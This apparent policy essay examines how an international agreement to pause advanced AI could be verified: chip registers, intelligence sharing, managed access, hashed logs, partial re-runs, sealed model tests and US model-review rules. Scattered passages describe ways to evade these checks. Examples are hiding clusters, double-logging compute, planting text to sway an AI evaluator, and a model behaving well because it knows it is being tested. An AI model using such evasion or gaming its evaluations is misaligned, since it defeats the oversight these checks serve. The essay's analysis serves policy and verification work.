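Chips, buildings and electricity are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty around them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) as a threat to human survival. The treaty would stop progress towards it, potentially for decades, while leaving existing AI in use. Its main parts are:

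- **Training.** Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval in advance, and smaller ones would need none.
- **Chips.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.
- **Research.** Members would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable, cheaper to train or easier to hide.
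- **Government.** An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checks, and could order a pause in a training run that showed worrying capabilities.
- **Enforcement.** Members would start with measures such as sanctions, and could use sabotage or military force as a last resort.

The upper limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what counted as frontier training in 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They admit that governments have no political will for such a treaty today and that its inspections could leak secrets. Many people who want AI development to slow down, including Dario Amodei, reject a halt of this kind. But a milder agreement would also need a way to learn what its members were doing, and few proposals describe how to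 do that in as much detail as this one.

The draft's accounting rules closely resemble the IAEA's. Each member would register its clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay in the accounts until inspectors certified their destruction.

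Other countries would check that the register is complete by looking for clusters missing from it. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat. A state could bury the power lines, but the digging would take a long time and be visible. Scher and colleagues also suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre.

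The table combines their estimates of how hard clusters are to find with the time each cluster would need for a training run at half its chips' peak speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a hundred times as long as one of 10²⁴.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
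| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Hard below about this size |

Intelligence services would have a good chance of catching a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a cluster small enough to hide would need years to finish it. The draft treaty's own limit is much harder to police, because a cluster of 1,000 chips, which other countries might not find, could exceed it in 12 days. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred such clusters.

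Better algorithms would make hiding even easier. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, or 43 days on 1,000 chips. IFP cites a possible rate of at least tenfold a year. The draft treaty bans research for this reason, but research leaves less physical evidence than anything else the treaty covers.

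The draft does include one indirect test for banned research. Approved training runs could use only techniques on an official list, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would suggest that someone had done banned research. This is the draft's closest equivalent to finding a uranium particle on a cotton swipe. It would work only if the developer used the discovery in a training run that inspectors were monitoring.

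### What intelligence services could learn about a developer

Satellites and sales records can show where chips are, but to find out what a developer is doing with them, an intelligence service needs a source inside the company or access to its computers. With either, it could plausibly obtain training plans, code, test results and incident logs, which are much of the private evidence a deciding body would want. The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. They expect a determined service to notice a large secret project, but a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape attention, and work inside a military base might be out of reach.

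IFP wants American agencies to collect this information systematically. It recommends a joint organisation for Chinese technology, drawing on the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. The organisation's targets would include Chinese regulators, AI executives, research leaders, companies' computer systems and chip makers. Analysts would see all the raw material, and AI specialists from private companies would help them interpret it. They would warn senior officials if Chinese development posed an imminent risk, or if a company was ignoring its safety commitments.

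IFP also recommends that the agencies find out where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and how they use them, much as American agencies track nuclear material in support of the IAEA. The US bureau that runs export controls would keep a registry of American AI chips, which would help the agencies notice missing ones. One reason for IFP's concern is that the United States may want a deal before engineers have finished the technical checks on chip use, and would then have to rely heavily on intelligence.

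These plans would serve the US government. They include no duty to inform an international body, and such a body would learn nothing from them about American developers. The chip registry would probably be the easiest part to share, because it would be compiled from sales records and would not expose any intelligence agents.

An intelligence service could not learn from a company's files that its model was safe, because the company does not know that either. Safety tests copied by a spy would have the same weaknesses as the originals. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might confirm that a model complied with a rule, such as a limit on the computing power used or on its risk-test score, and still need a separate analysis to know whether the rule reduced the danger.

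Files can still show that a model is dangerous. A genuine record of a serious incident, or of a failed test that managers ignored, would be strong evidence. Stealing the weights would reveal more, since the thief could test the model for as long as it liked. But the thief would then also have the dangerous model, and would find it hard to show an international body the results without admitting the theft.

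### The Information Consolidation division

Under the draft treaty, the technical body's Information Consolidation division would receive all this material. States would have to submit their chip registers and notices of transfers. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, they would also have to give the technical body supervised access to the training code and data. They could choose whether to share intelligence. Scher and colleagues give the technical body no spy service of its own, because no international body has had one that was good enough, and because states that fear superintelligence already have strong reasons to watch one another.

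The division would have to protect state and commercial secrets and keep secure channels for reports, including anonymous reports. Scher and colleagues say the division must convince intelligence services that sharing poses minimal risk to their methods. They cite as a precedent the rule, common among allied services, that nobody may pass on shared information without the supplying service's permission.

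Another clause undermines this protection. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, and may not "filter or withhold" anything from them. If an American agent learned of a hidden data centre in China and the United States reported it to the division, the division would have to send the report to Beijing, where officials could try to work out who had talked. The United States would probably withhold the report or remove the details that made it convincing. A Chinese engineer who used the anonymous channel would run a similar risk, because the content of her report might reveal her identity even though the draft protects it. Exempting intelligence and whistleblowers' reports from the clause would help, but both powers would then have to accept that the body held accusations they could not read.

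States would also promise not to interfere with one another's "national technical means", which the draft defines to include cyber and signals intelligence as well as satellites. Arms control treaties have long protected satellites in this way. Extending this protection to hacking is awkward because a company that secures its network against thieves also keeps out a foreign service looking for violations. The draft protects only methods consistent with international law, and leaves open whether breaking into a private company's network would qualify. IFP wants American agencies to help companies mislead foreign spies, but some of that deception could count as illegal concealment under the draft.

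The division could analyse a tip but not act on it. The Executive Council would decide whether to ask for more information, drop the matter or order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

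A challenge inspection would need consensus on the Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. In 1993, North Korea could refuse to admit the IAEA, but it could not stop the agency's Board from demanding access.

Under this timetable, a country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. That is fast for diplomacy, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish an illegal training run in just over a day. Inspectors who arrived afterwards would find the chips, but the new model might already have been moved.

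### False, selective and unequal intelligence

An AI inspectorate could check documents for forgery, as the IAEA did with the Niger papers, but it would probably depend on documents more often, since so much of the evidence is files. A tip that names a building could justify an inspection, but a leaked memo about a dangerous model should lead first to questions for the developer and a request for the original records. The draft requires "credible information" before a challenge inspection but does not define the term.

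The IAEA receives tips that can be weakened by selective sharing. This might matter less with both the United States and China on the Council, since each would have a reason to expose what the other left out. But it would not help with violations that neither had noticed or that both preferred to ignore. The two might also agree too easily about a developer in a third country, which would have no vote.

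Most members would have no intelligence service able to check what the two powers told them. Under the draft, the Council could share sensitive information with members it selected, and the others would have to trust the Council. The technical body could reduce this dependence by buying commercial satellite images and collecting electricity data, which Scher and colleagues consider less sensitive than other sources. IFP suggests that countries with national AI institutes jointly build up their technical capacity for verification. Both measures could help a small country judge a claim about a large data centre, but neither would give it a source inside a developer.

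### How the United States used UN inspectors to spy on Iraq

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 war to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM installed cameras at Iraqi factories and research sites, and eventually monitored more than 300 of them. For three years, inspectors drove to the sites to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

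*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reports that the American technicians who installed and maintained the system were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relay stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages travel in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites have difficulty picking them up. The messages were useful to American military planners but mostly unrelated to banned weapons. UNSCOM's chairman at the time, Rolf Ekeus, and his successor, Richard Butler, denied knowing about the operation.

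Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted the story, because Iraqi technicians kept taking the stations apart and should have noticed anything unusual. The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not comment on whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

The US government did confirm a separate operation, which UNSCOM had requested. American equipment intercepted coded radio messages from the Iraqi security services that were hiding weapons from inspectors. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The same services guarded Saddam Hussein, and press reports said the information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December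 1998. An inspectorate can therefore serve one member state's military aims even when the inspectorate's leaders have approved the method.

Gellman reported that American officials had considered the danger that the hidden antennas would discredit arms inspections, but thought discovery unlikely and the stakes high enough to justify the risk. They also wanted a source of information that did not depend on an international body. An intelligence service with a technician inside a rival's largest AI data centre would have the same motives, and could hope to steal model weights as well as intercept messages.

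Iraq had banned the inspections in August 1998 and the monitoring in October, months before the first reports of the scandal, so the scandal did not stop the inspections. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it now had evidence. Springer writes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Butler, Ekeus and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, feared the charges would make future arms agreements harder to verify.

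In December 1999 the Security Council voted 11 to 0, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, to replace UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC (United Nations, 1999). UNSCOM had borrowed many of its experts from governments. Under the UN Security Council's *UN Resolution 1284*, UNMOVIC's staff were to be international civil servants from as many countries as possible, and the UN Charter forbids such staff to take instructions from any government. National intelligence agencies could give UNMOVIC information but could expect none in return.

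Scher and colleagues' draft takes almost the opposite approach. Inspectors representing the United States and China would approve the larger training runs in person, and both governments would receive everything the technical body learned. The arrangement is mutual between those two countries, but Japan or France would have to admit inspectors from both and would receive only what the Council chose to share.

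UNMOVIC's rules would suit such countries better, but Washington and Beijing would each probably not trust neutral staff to monitor the other. A compromise would be to use neutral inspectors everywhere except in the United States and China. The host country and the inspectorate could also both examine any monitoring equipment before it was installed in a data centre. This check would be useful but could still miss something. Iraqi technicians repeatedly dismantled UNSCOM's relay stations and, if Gellman's sources were right, missed the antennas.

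## Can a developer's claims be checked without handing over its secrets?

Espionage like the American operation in Iraq gives a host good reason to limit what inspectors see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for doing so. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of a particular site. The host can then insist on managed access, which lets it shield its secrets as long as the inspectors can still answer the agreed question. Researchers have since proposed similar methods for computing that would let an outside body check a statement about a training run without seeing the model.

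### Managed access at chemical sites

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The accusing country names the site, the rule it thinks the host has broken and its reasons. The accusing country's citizens may not join the inspection team, but it may send an observer. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. After they land, it has up to 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to let them in.

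While the two sides negotiate, the inspectors can film the exits, check departing lorries, and take air and soil samples around the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars as they leave. This limit matters little at a chemical weapons plant, but someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a drive in their pocket. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty avoids this gap by allowing searches of people.

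Once the inspectors are inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or related breakdown products. It can also require the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive area.

In exchange, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must try to offer another way to settle the concern. The host can shield things for national security reasons, but not to hide a violation. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider adequate, and may not keep irrelevant material.

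Some of these measures would work well in a data centre. A host could cover its cooling system and network layout while inspectors counted chips, and inspectors could choose racks at random. Logging off the computers would not work, because they hold almost all the evidence. An AI inspectorate would need a way to run a query on a computer and see only the result, much as a chemical inspector learns whether a listed substance is present but not what else is in the sample.

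### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

No OPCW member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the organisation's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). That was still true in February 2026, when FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026) discussed the mechanism. Yet members have often accused others of non-compliance. The United States, for example, has reported since 2011 that it cannot certify Iran's compliance. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, thinks members hold back mainly because the accused country might refuse access or retaliate by demanding inspections of its accuser.

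The OPCW's voting rules are not the obstacle to challenge inspections. Blocking one takes three-quarters of the Executive Council, according to Trapp's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). The Council has 41 members, so that means 31 votes. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States or China could block an inspection alone.

Members have preferred milder steps. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain formally asked Russia for clarification, which the treaty also provides for. Russia replied eight days later, and France wrote to the OPCW about it again in May (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026)). The OPCW has also investigated suspected chemical attacks at the victim's request, as in Ukraine. But a victim wants inspectors to see the evidence, so these visits show little about how managed access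 would work with a reluctant host.

Nobody therefore knows whether the rules would work in a real dispute. They have not reassured Israel, which signed the convention but never ratified it, partly because it feared challenge inspections at its nuclear sites, according to FDD. Preparations are also incomplete. As of May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country.

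Inspectors can also miss a good deal despite years of access to a country. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and several missions worked there under the Assad government. In May 2026, a year and a half after that government fell, an OPCW team found undeclared chemical munitions there, including rockets of the type that Syrian forces fired at Ghouta in 2013 (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)).

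If an AI inspectorate could act only when one member accused another, it might rarely act. Routine random checks would avoid this because they don't require an accusation. Most of the technical proposals use such checks.

### Sealing the records

These proposals depend on records that a developer cannot later change without being detected. A cryptographic hash, the digital fingerprint that would let an employee check her company's declaration, can reveal such changes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string.

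A developer could seal the records of a training run as follows:

1. During training, it regularly saves the model's weights, along with the code, the settings and a list of the data it has used.
2. It calculates a hash of each file and sends the inspectorate only the hashes, which the inspectorate dates and stores.
3. If a question comes up months later, the developer produces the original file for an agreed checker, who hashes it again and compares the two strings.

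Short records need extra protection. If a company sent a hash of the number of incidents in a month, an outsider could hash every number from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it, and revealing that number only when it discloses the record.

The developer can send a single hash that covers millions of files. To produce it, the developer combines the files' hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash is left. This takes 20 rounds for a log of 1,048,576 entries. The developer can later prove that any one entry was in the log by revealing that entry and 20 hashes.

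None of this needs new technology, so a deciding body could ask for it now. If OpenAI had filed daily hashes of its agents' logs, inspectors could have confirmed in September that its records of the Medicare breach were the ones it had sealed in June. The hashes would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner, though, and a developer can also seal a false record.

### Re-running parts of a training run

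Inspectors can check whether sealed records are true by repeating some of the training. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, so anyone who has the code, the data and the weights from the start of a segment can rerun that segment and should get the same weights as the developer.

1. The developer files its hashes, which fixes the contents of the log.
2. The inspectors choose segments at random. They must do this after the first step, or the developer could falsify only the segments it knew they would skip.
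3. The developer loads the files for those segments into a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them. The computers there check the files against the hashes.
4. The computers redo the segments and compare the results with the weights in the log.
5. The inspectors learn only whether they match.

Suppose 5% of the segments are false and a re-run always exposes a false one. A single random check has a 95% chance of missing them. The chance that 60 checks all miss them is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so 60 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment.

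The number of checks needed barely depends on the length of the log, so inspectors have to repeat only a small share of a long run. If a 30-day run is divided into 10,000 segments of just over four minutes each, 60 segments are 0.6% of the work. A trusted cluster a tenth the size of the original could repeat them in less than two days. Smaller deceptions take more checks to catch. If only 1% of the segments were false, 60 checks would find at least one about 45% of the time, and inspectors would need about 300 to reach 95%.

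An honest re-run might not match the original exactly, because chips that work in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors would have to allow small discrepancies, and a developer could try to hide changes within that margin. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. A developer might do a calculation once and log it twice. Both entries would pass, and its chips would have been free to do something else for half the logged time.

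The biggest practical difficulty is the trusted data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect that, in some situations where countries would need these checks, governments would guard code and weights about as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

### Comparing the total with the chips

Re-running logged work can show that the log's entries are true, but not that the log is complete. To check for missing entries, inspectors can compare the logged work with the amount the chips could have done, much as the IAEA compares a plant's accounts with its measured stock of plutonium.

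Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's top speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is:

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

If the developer declared one run of 10²⁵ FLOP that month, the figures agree. If it declared a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it has to account for about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP more. The chips might have been idle, broken or serving customers. An electricity meter could help rule out idle chips, and the inspectors could re-run some of the work the developer says it did for customers.

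The result is only as accurate as the estimate of the chips' speed. A 10% error would be about 10²⁴ operations, enough for the largest training run that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow. Chips also work faster with less precise numbers, so their speed depends on the job. Baker and colleagues list predicting how efficiently a cluster should run a given job as an unsolved problem.

The two checks are more useful together. Even if the total matches, about 5% of the log could still be false after 60 clean re-runs. For this data centre, 5% of a month's work is 5 × 10²³ operations, which is half the draft treaty's limit but 50 times the size at which a run would need approval. If inspectors checked only 60 segments in a whole year, that 5% would be about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the limit. They would need nearly 400 clean re-runs to bring the amount that could be false below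 the limit of 10²⁴.

### Checks that need little or no code

Some proposals would avoid most of the secrecy problem by measuring the chips from outside. In one version, while the chips are running a finished model for customers, an inspector reviews the code once and records how much power the chips draw. After that, inspectors monitor only the power draw and investigate if the pattern changes. Scher and Thiergart think that without the initial code review, a government could easily disguise training as ordinary use, for example by accepting a 20% slower training run.

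They are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, whereas chips that generate text for customers send out very little data. A data centre could therefore divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to everything else.

For example, suppose a model has a trillion weights, an update takes two bytes per weight, and each group's outside connection carries 10 megabytes a second. Sending one full update would take 2.3 days, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. But generating 100,000 tokens of text a second would use less than a megabyte a second. Inspectors could check the network equipment in person and install cameras, without reading any code.

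This would be a good way to police a pause on very large training runs, because one group of 128 H100s would need decades to perform 10²⁶ operations. It is less suitable for a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which one group could reach alone within months. The restriction could also hinder legitimate image and video generation services. Developers might also find training methods that exchange updates less often.

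### Testing a model inside a sealed computer

None of these checks shows how a model behaves. If a developer states that its model failed a test of biological weapons skills, inspectors need to repeat the test. The developer will not want to hand over the weights, and the testers will want to keep their questions secret so that the developer can't train the model to give reassuring answers.

Both sides could use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs only approved programs and keeps its data hidden even from the machine's owner. A test could work like this:

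1. Both sides read and approve the testing program.
2. The computer produces a signed statement that it is running that program and no other.
3. The developer sends the weights and the testers send their questions, both in encrypted form.
4. The program hashes the weights and confirms that they match the model the developer actually uses.
5. It runs the test, releases the agreed result and erases everything else.

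The fourth step prevents the developer from submitting a safer model than the one its staff or customers use. It works only if inspectors know which model is in use, so they would also need reliable records from the computers that run it.

Nvidia already sells AI chips with a version of this technology, called Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of such tests to be possible soon, but warn that today's chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. A government that hosted the computer would also have unlimited time to tamper with it.

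Sealed tests also have limits. A fixed program can run only the tests both sides approved, so it cannot follow up surprising answers or try new prompts as human testers do. As in any other test, a model can behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Each result also reveals a little about the model. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so the two sides would have to limit the number of questions as well as their content.

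### Letting an AI system read the files

Much of a developer's private evidence is in incident reports, messages and internal reviews. A simple program cannot judge whether a manager ignored a failed safety test, but an AI evaluator might be able to. IFP describes a trusted AI system that would read the confidential files and give the shortest answer that settles the question, such as "the developer has not broken the agreement." Its memory would then be wiped, which is not possible with human evaluators such as METR's staff at Anthropic.

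Both sides would have to trust the evaluator. American officials would fear that a Chinese model's makers had trained it to overlook certain violations, and Chinese officials would fear the same of an American one. A developer could also plant text in its files to influence the verdict. A mistaken verdict would be hard to challenge, because explaining it could reveal the secrets the arrangement was meant to protect.

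The two sides could first test the evaluator on files in which each had hidden some violations, and count how many it missed. That would give an error rate, although a determined developer might hide real violations more carefully. Scher and Thiergart write that AI-based methods depend on favourable developments in the technology. Until the error rate is known to be low, an AI verdict would be more useful for choosing where human inspectors should look than for deciding on a pause.

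### How close the methods are to use

The table combines Scher and Thiergart's estimates with the obstacles that they and Baker and colleagues describe.

| Method | When it could be ready | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and counting them in person | Within a year | Governments must admit inspectors |
| Monitoring devices beside existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, about another year to make and install | Both sides must trust the device and its tamper-proof case |
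| Secure monitoring inside new chips | At least 2 years, then over a year to replace enough old chips | Hidden flaws in the design or manufacture |
| Partial re-running | Once both sides have a data centre they trust | Code designed to fool the check |
| Sealed testing | Basic versions soon | Attacks by a government on the chips |
| AI evaluator | Depends on progress in AI | Finding a system both sides trust |

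The development times in Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 report are best read as the time needed after serious work begins. A device that needed one to two years could have been ready by now if someone had started immediately, but IFP wrote in 2026 that most of the promising technologies had not yet become working prototypes. By what IFP called an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them.

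IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, a small fraction of what Anthropic plans to spend on its work with Accenture. IFP also proposes a competition in which teams run their own small clusters under mock agreements, with prizes for cheating undetected and for catching cheats. The results would give a deciding body a measurement it now lacks of how often these checks fail against people trying to defeat them.

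Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues expect that, for now, determined states could get around the first three, which are technical. An agreement made soon would therefore depend mostly on the other three, along with inspectors counting chips.

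### Undeclared sites and dangerous models

Even a perfect log from every declared data centre would not show whether a secret one exists. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared work, and for now it falls largely to intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart would prefer to track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Tracking would work better for new chips than for the millions already in use, which nobody has tracked centrally. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with only a few thousand chips.

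These methods are also much more useful for verifying facts about computation than for judging danger. Inspectors could confirm that a run used 10²⁵ operations, or that its data excluded certain virology papers, without learning whether the model would try to escape human control. Confirmed facts would still be useful in a dispute about a pause, because governments could agree on them even if they disagreed about what they meant.

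### Would China accept these checks?

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, judges that China cannot accept an agreement giving third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. The institute does not say whether China would accept indirect access, for example through a sealed computer.

Some methods avoid this objection. Inspectors can count chips, read electricity meters and check network connections without seeing weights or code. A hash of a properly protected file reveals nothing useful about its contents. China could accept all of these methods and still keep its models secret, though its officials might object to foreign inspectors entering its data centres.

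Re-running and sealed testing only partly protect a developer's secrets. No foreign inspector would read the weights, but China would have to load them into a computer that foreigners had helped to design or check. If the chips were American, Chinese officials would have to consider whether someone had built in a way to copy the data. They would have reason to worry, because antennas were reportedly hidden in the UN inspectors' relay stations in Iraq.

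One compromise would be to put the trusted computers in China, under joint guard and with no outside network connection, so that the weights never leave the country. The United States would have to worry about tampering instead, and would want the same access to the hardware before and after each test. American developers would need a similar facility at home, with Chinese inspectors present.

Better technology would not give the United States or China a reason to agree. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. IFP's partial reply is that good verification would make a narrower, less disruptive agreement possible. Without it, governments that wanted a reliable deal might have to shut down whole data centres. Washington and Beijing could start with chip counts and network limits, which expose neither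 side's models, to test how much of the problem is secrecy.

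## Who may see models and findings that a government treats as security secrets?

Sealed computers and managed access would protect a developer's secrets from its rivals. But a government can object to disclosure even when the developer does not, as the White House did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI. An international body could expect stronger objections, since some of its members would be countries that the United States trusts less than it trusts Britain.

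### Why a test result can be dangerous

Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders can fix them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. A tester who confirms this ability may end up with a list of flaws that would help attackers until the software's makers issue fixes and users install them. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may leave the tester with usable instructions, which no software update can make harmless.

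| Part of a finding | What an attacker gains | How long it stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Knowledge of which model is worth stealing | Until equally capable models are common |
| The prompts that worked | A way to get the same help from the model | Until the developer blocks them |
| Software flaws the model found | A way into systems that have the flaw | Until users install a fix |
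| Instructions for a weapon | The instructions themselves | Indefinitely |

A body considering a pause would mainly need the model's test score and an outline of how the testers got it. UK AISI, for example, published Mythos Preview's success rate in its hacking exercises without publishing the attacks the model used. The risk of helping attackers is therefore a good reason to withhold prompts, flaws and instructions, but a weaker reason to withhold the overall result.

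Sharing details with an ally gives spies more people and computers to target. A government may also want to keep some software flaws secret so that it can use them for its own spying. The National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and the US government has a standing procedure for deciding whether to report a newly found flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret for intelligence work. An ally that learned of such a flaw could make it useless by fixing it.

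### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its third section, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. The test is a classified benchmark of the model's advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold that the agencies set.
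3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, although Breaking Defense describes it as a period before publication. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

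The order rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that developers can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label, because the NSA applies it using a benchmark they cannot see or contest. His complaint is fair for models already on sale, but the NSA would find it hard to label an unreleased model that the developer had never let it run.

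The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold if it was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of other gaps, such as major developers declining to take part or a review too short to identify the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target. An international body that collected such details from several countries would be an even more attractive target.

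### The unpublished framework

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios, which spoke to people briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to see the framework, summarises those reports in its brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026).

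By this account, the framework covers closed models whose advanced abilities might endanger national security, but it does not clearly define which abilities are advanced or what counts as a danger. Open models are exempt. During the review, the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees' use of it. If the account is right about the restriction on employees, the framework would affect internal deployment, unlike most rules tied to release, and a developer might have to do its own research without its best model for a month.

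The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark. Asked about the rest, a White House official told Axios that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Hiding the benchmark and its threshold makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how the government chooses trusted partners.

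The White House went through the framework with a selected group of companies on 4 August but largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Groups on the left and right have asked for its publication. The nonprofit Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration has a record of using regulatory power to play companies off against one another, and that secret criteria would make this easier.

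The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it. Protect Democracy had requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages with almost everything of substance blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

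For a deciding body, the most important unknown is whether the framework forbids developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unanswered on 13 October. The White House has refused to say whether any foreign government is a trusted partner.

### Did CAISI stop publishing?

CAISI, the US testing centre, was the obvious source of public findings about American models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), published on 10 June, relayed a report, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Later that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd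 Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's work had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

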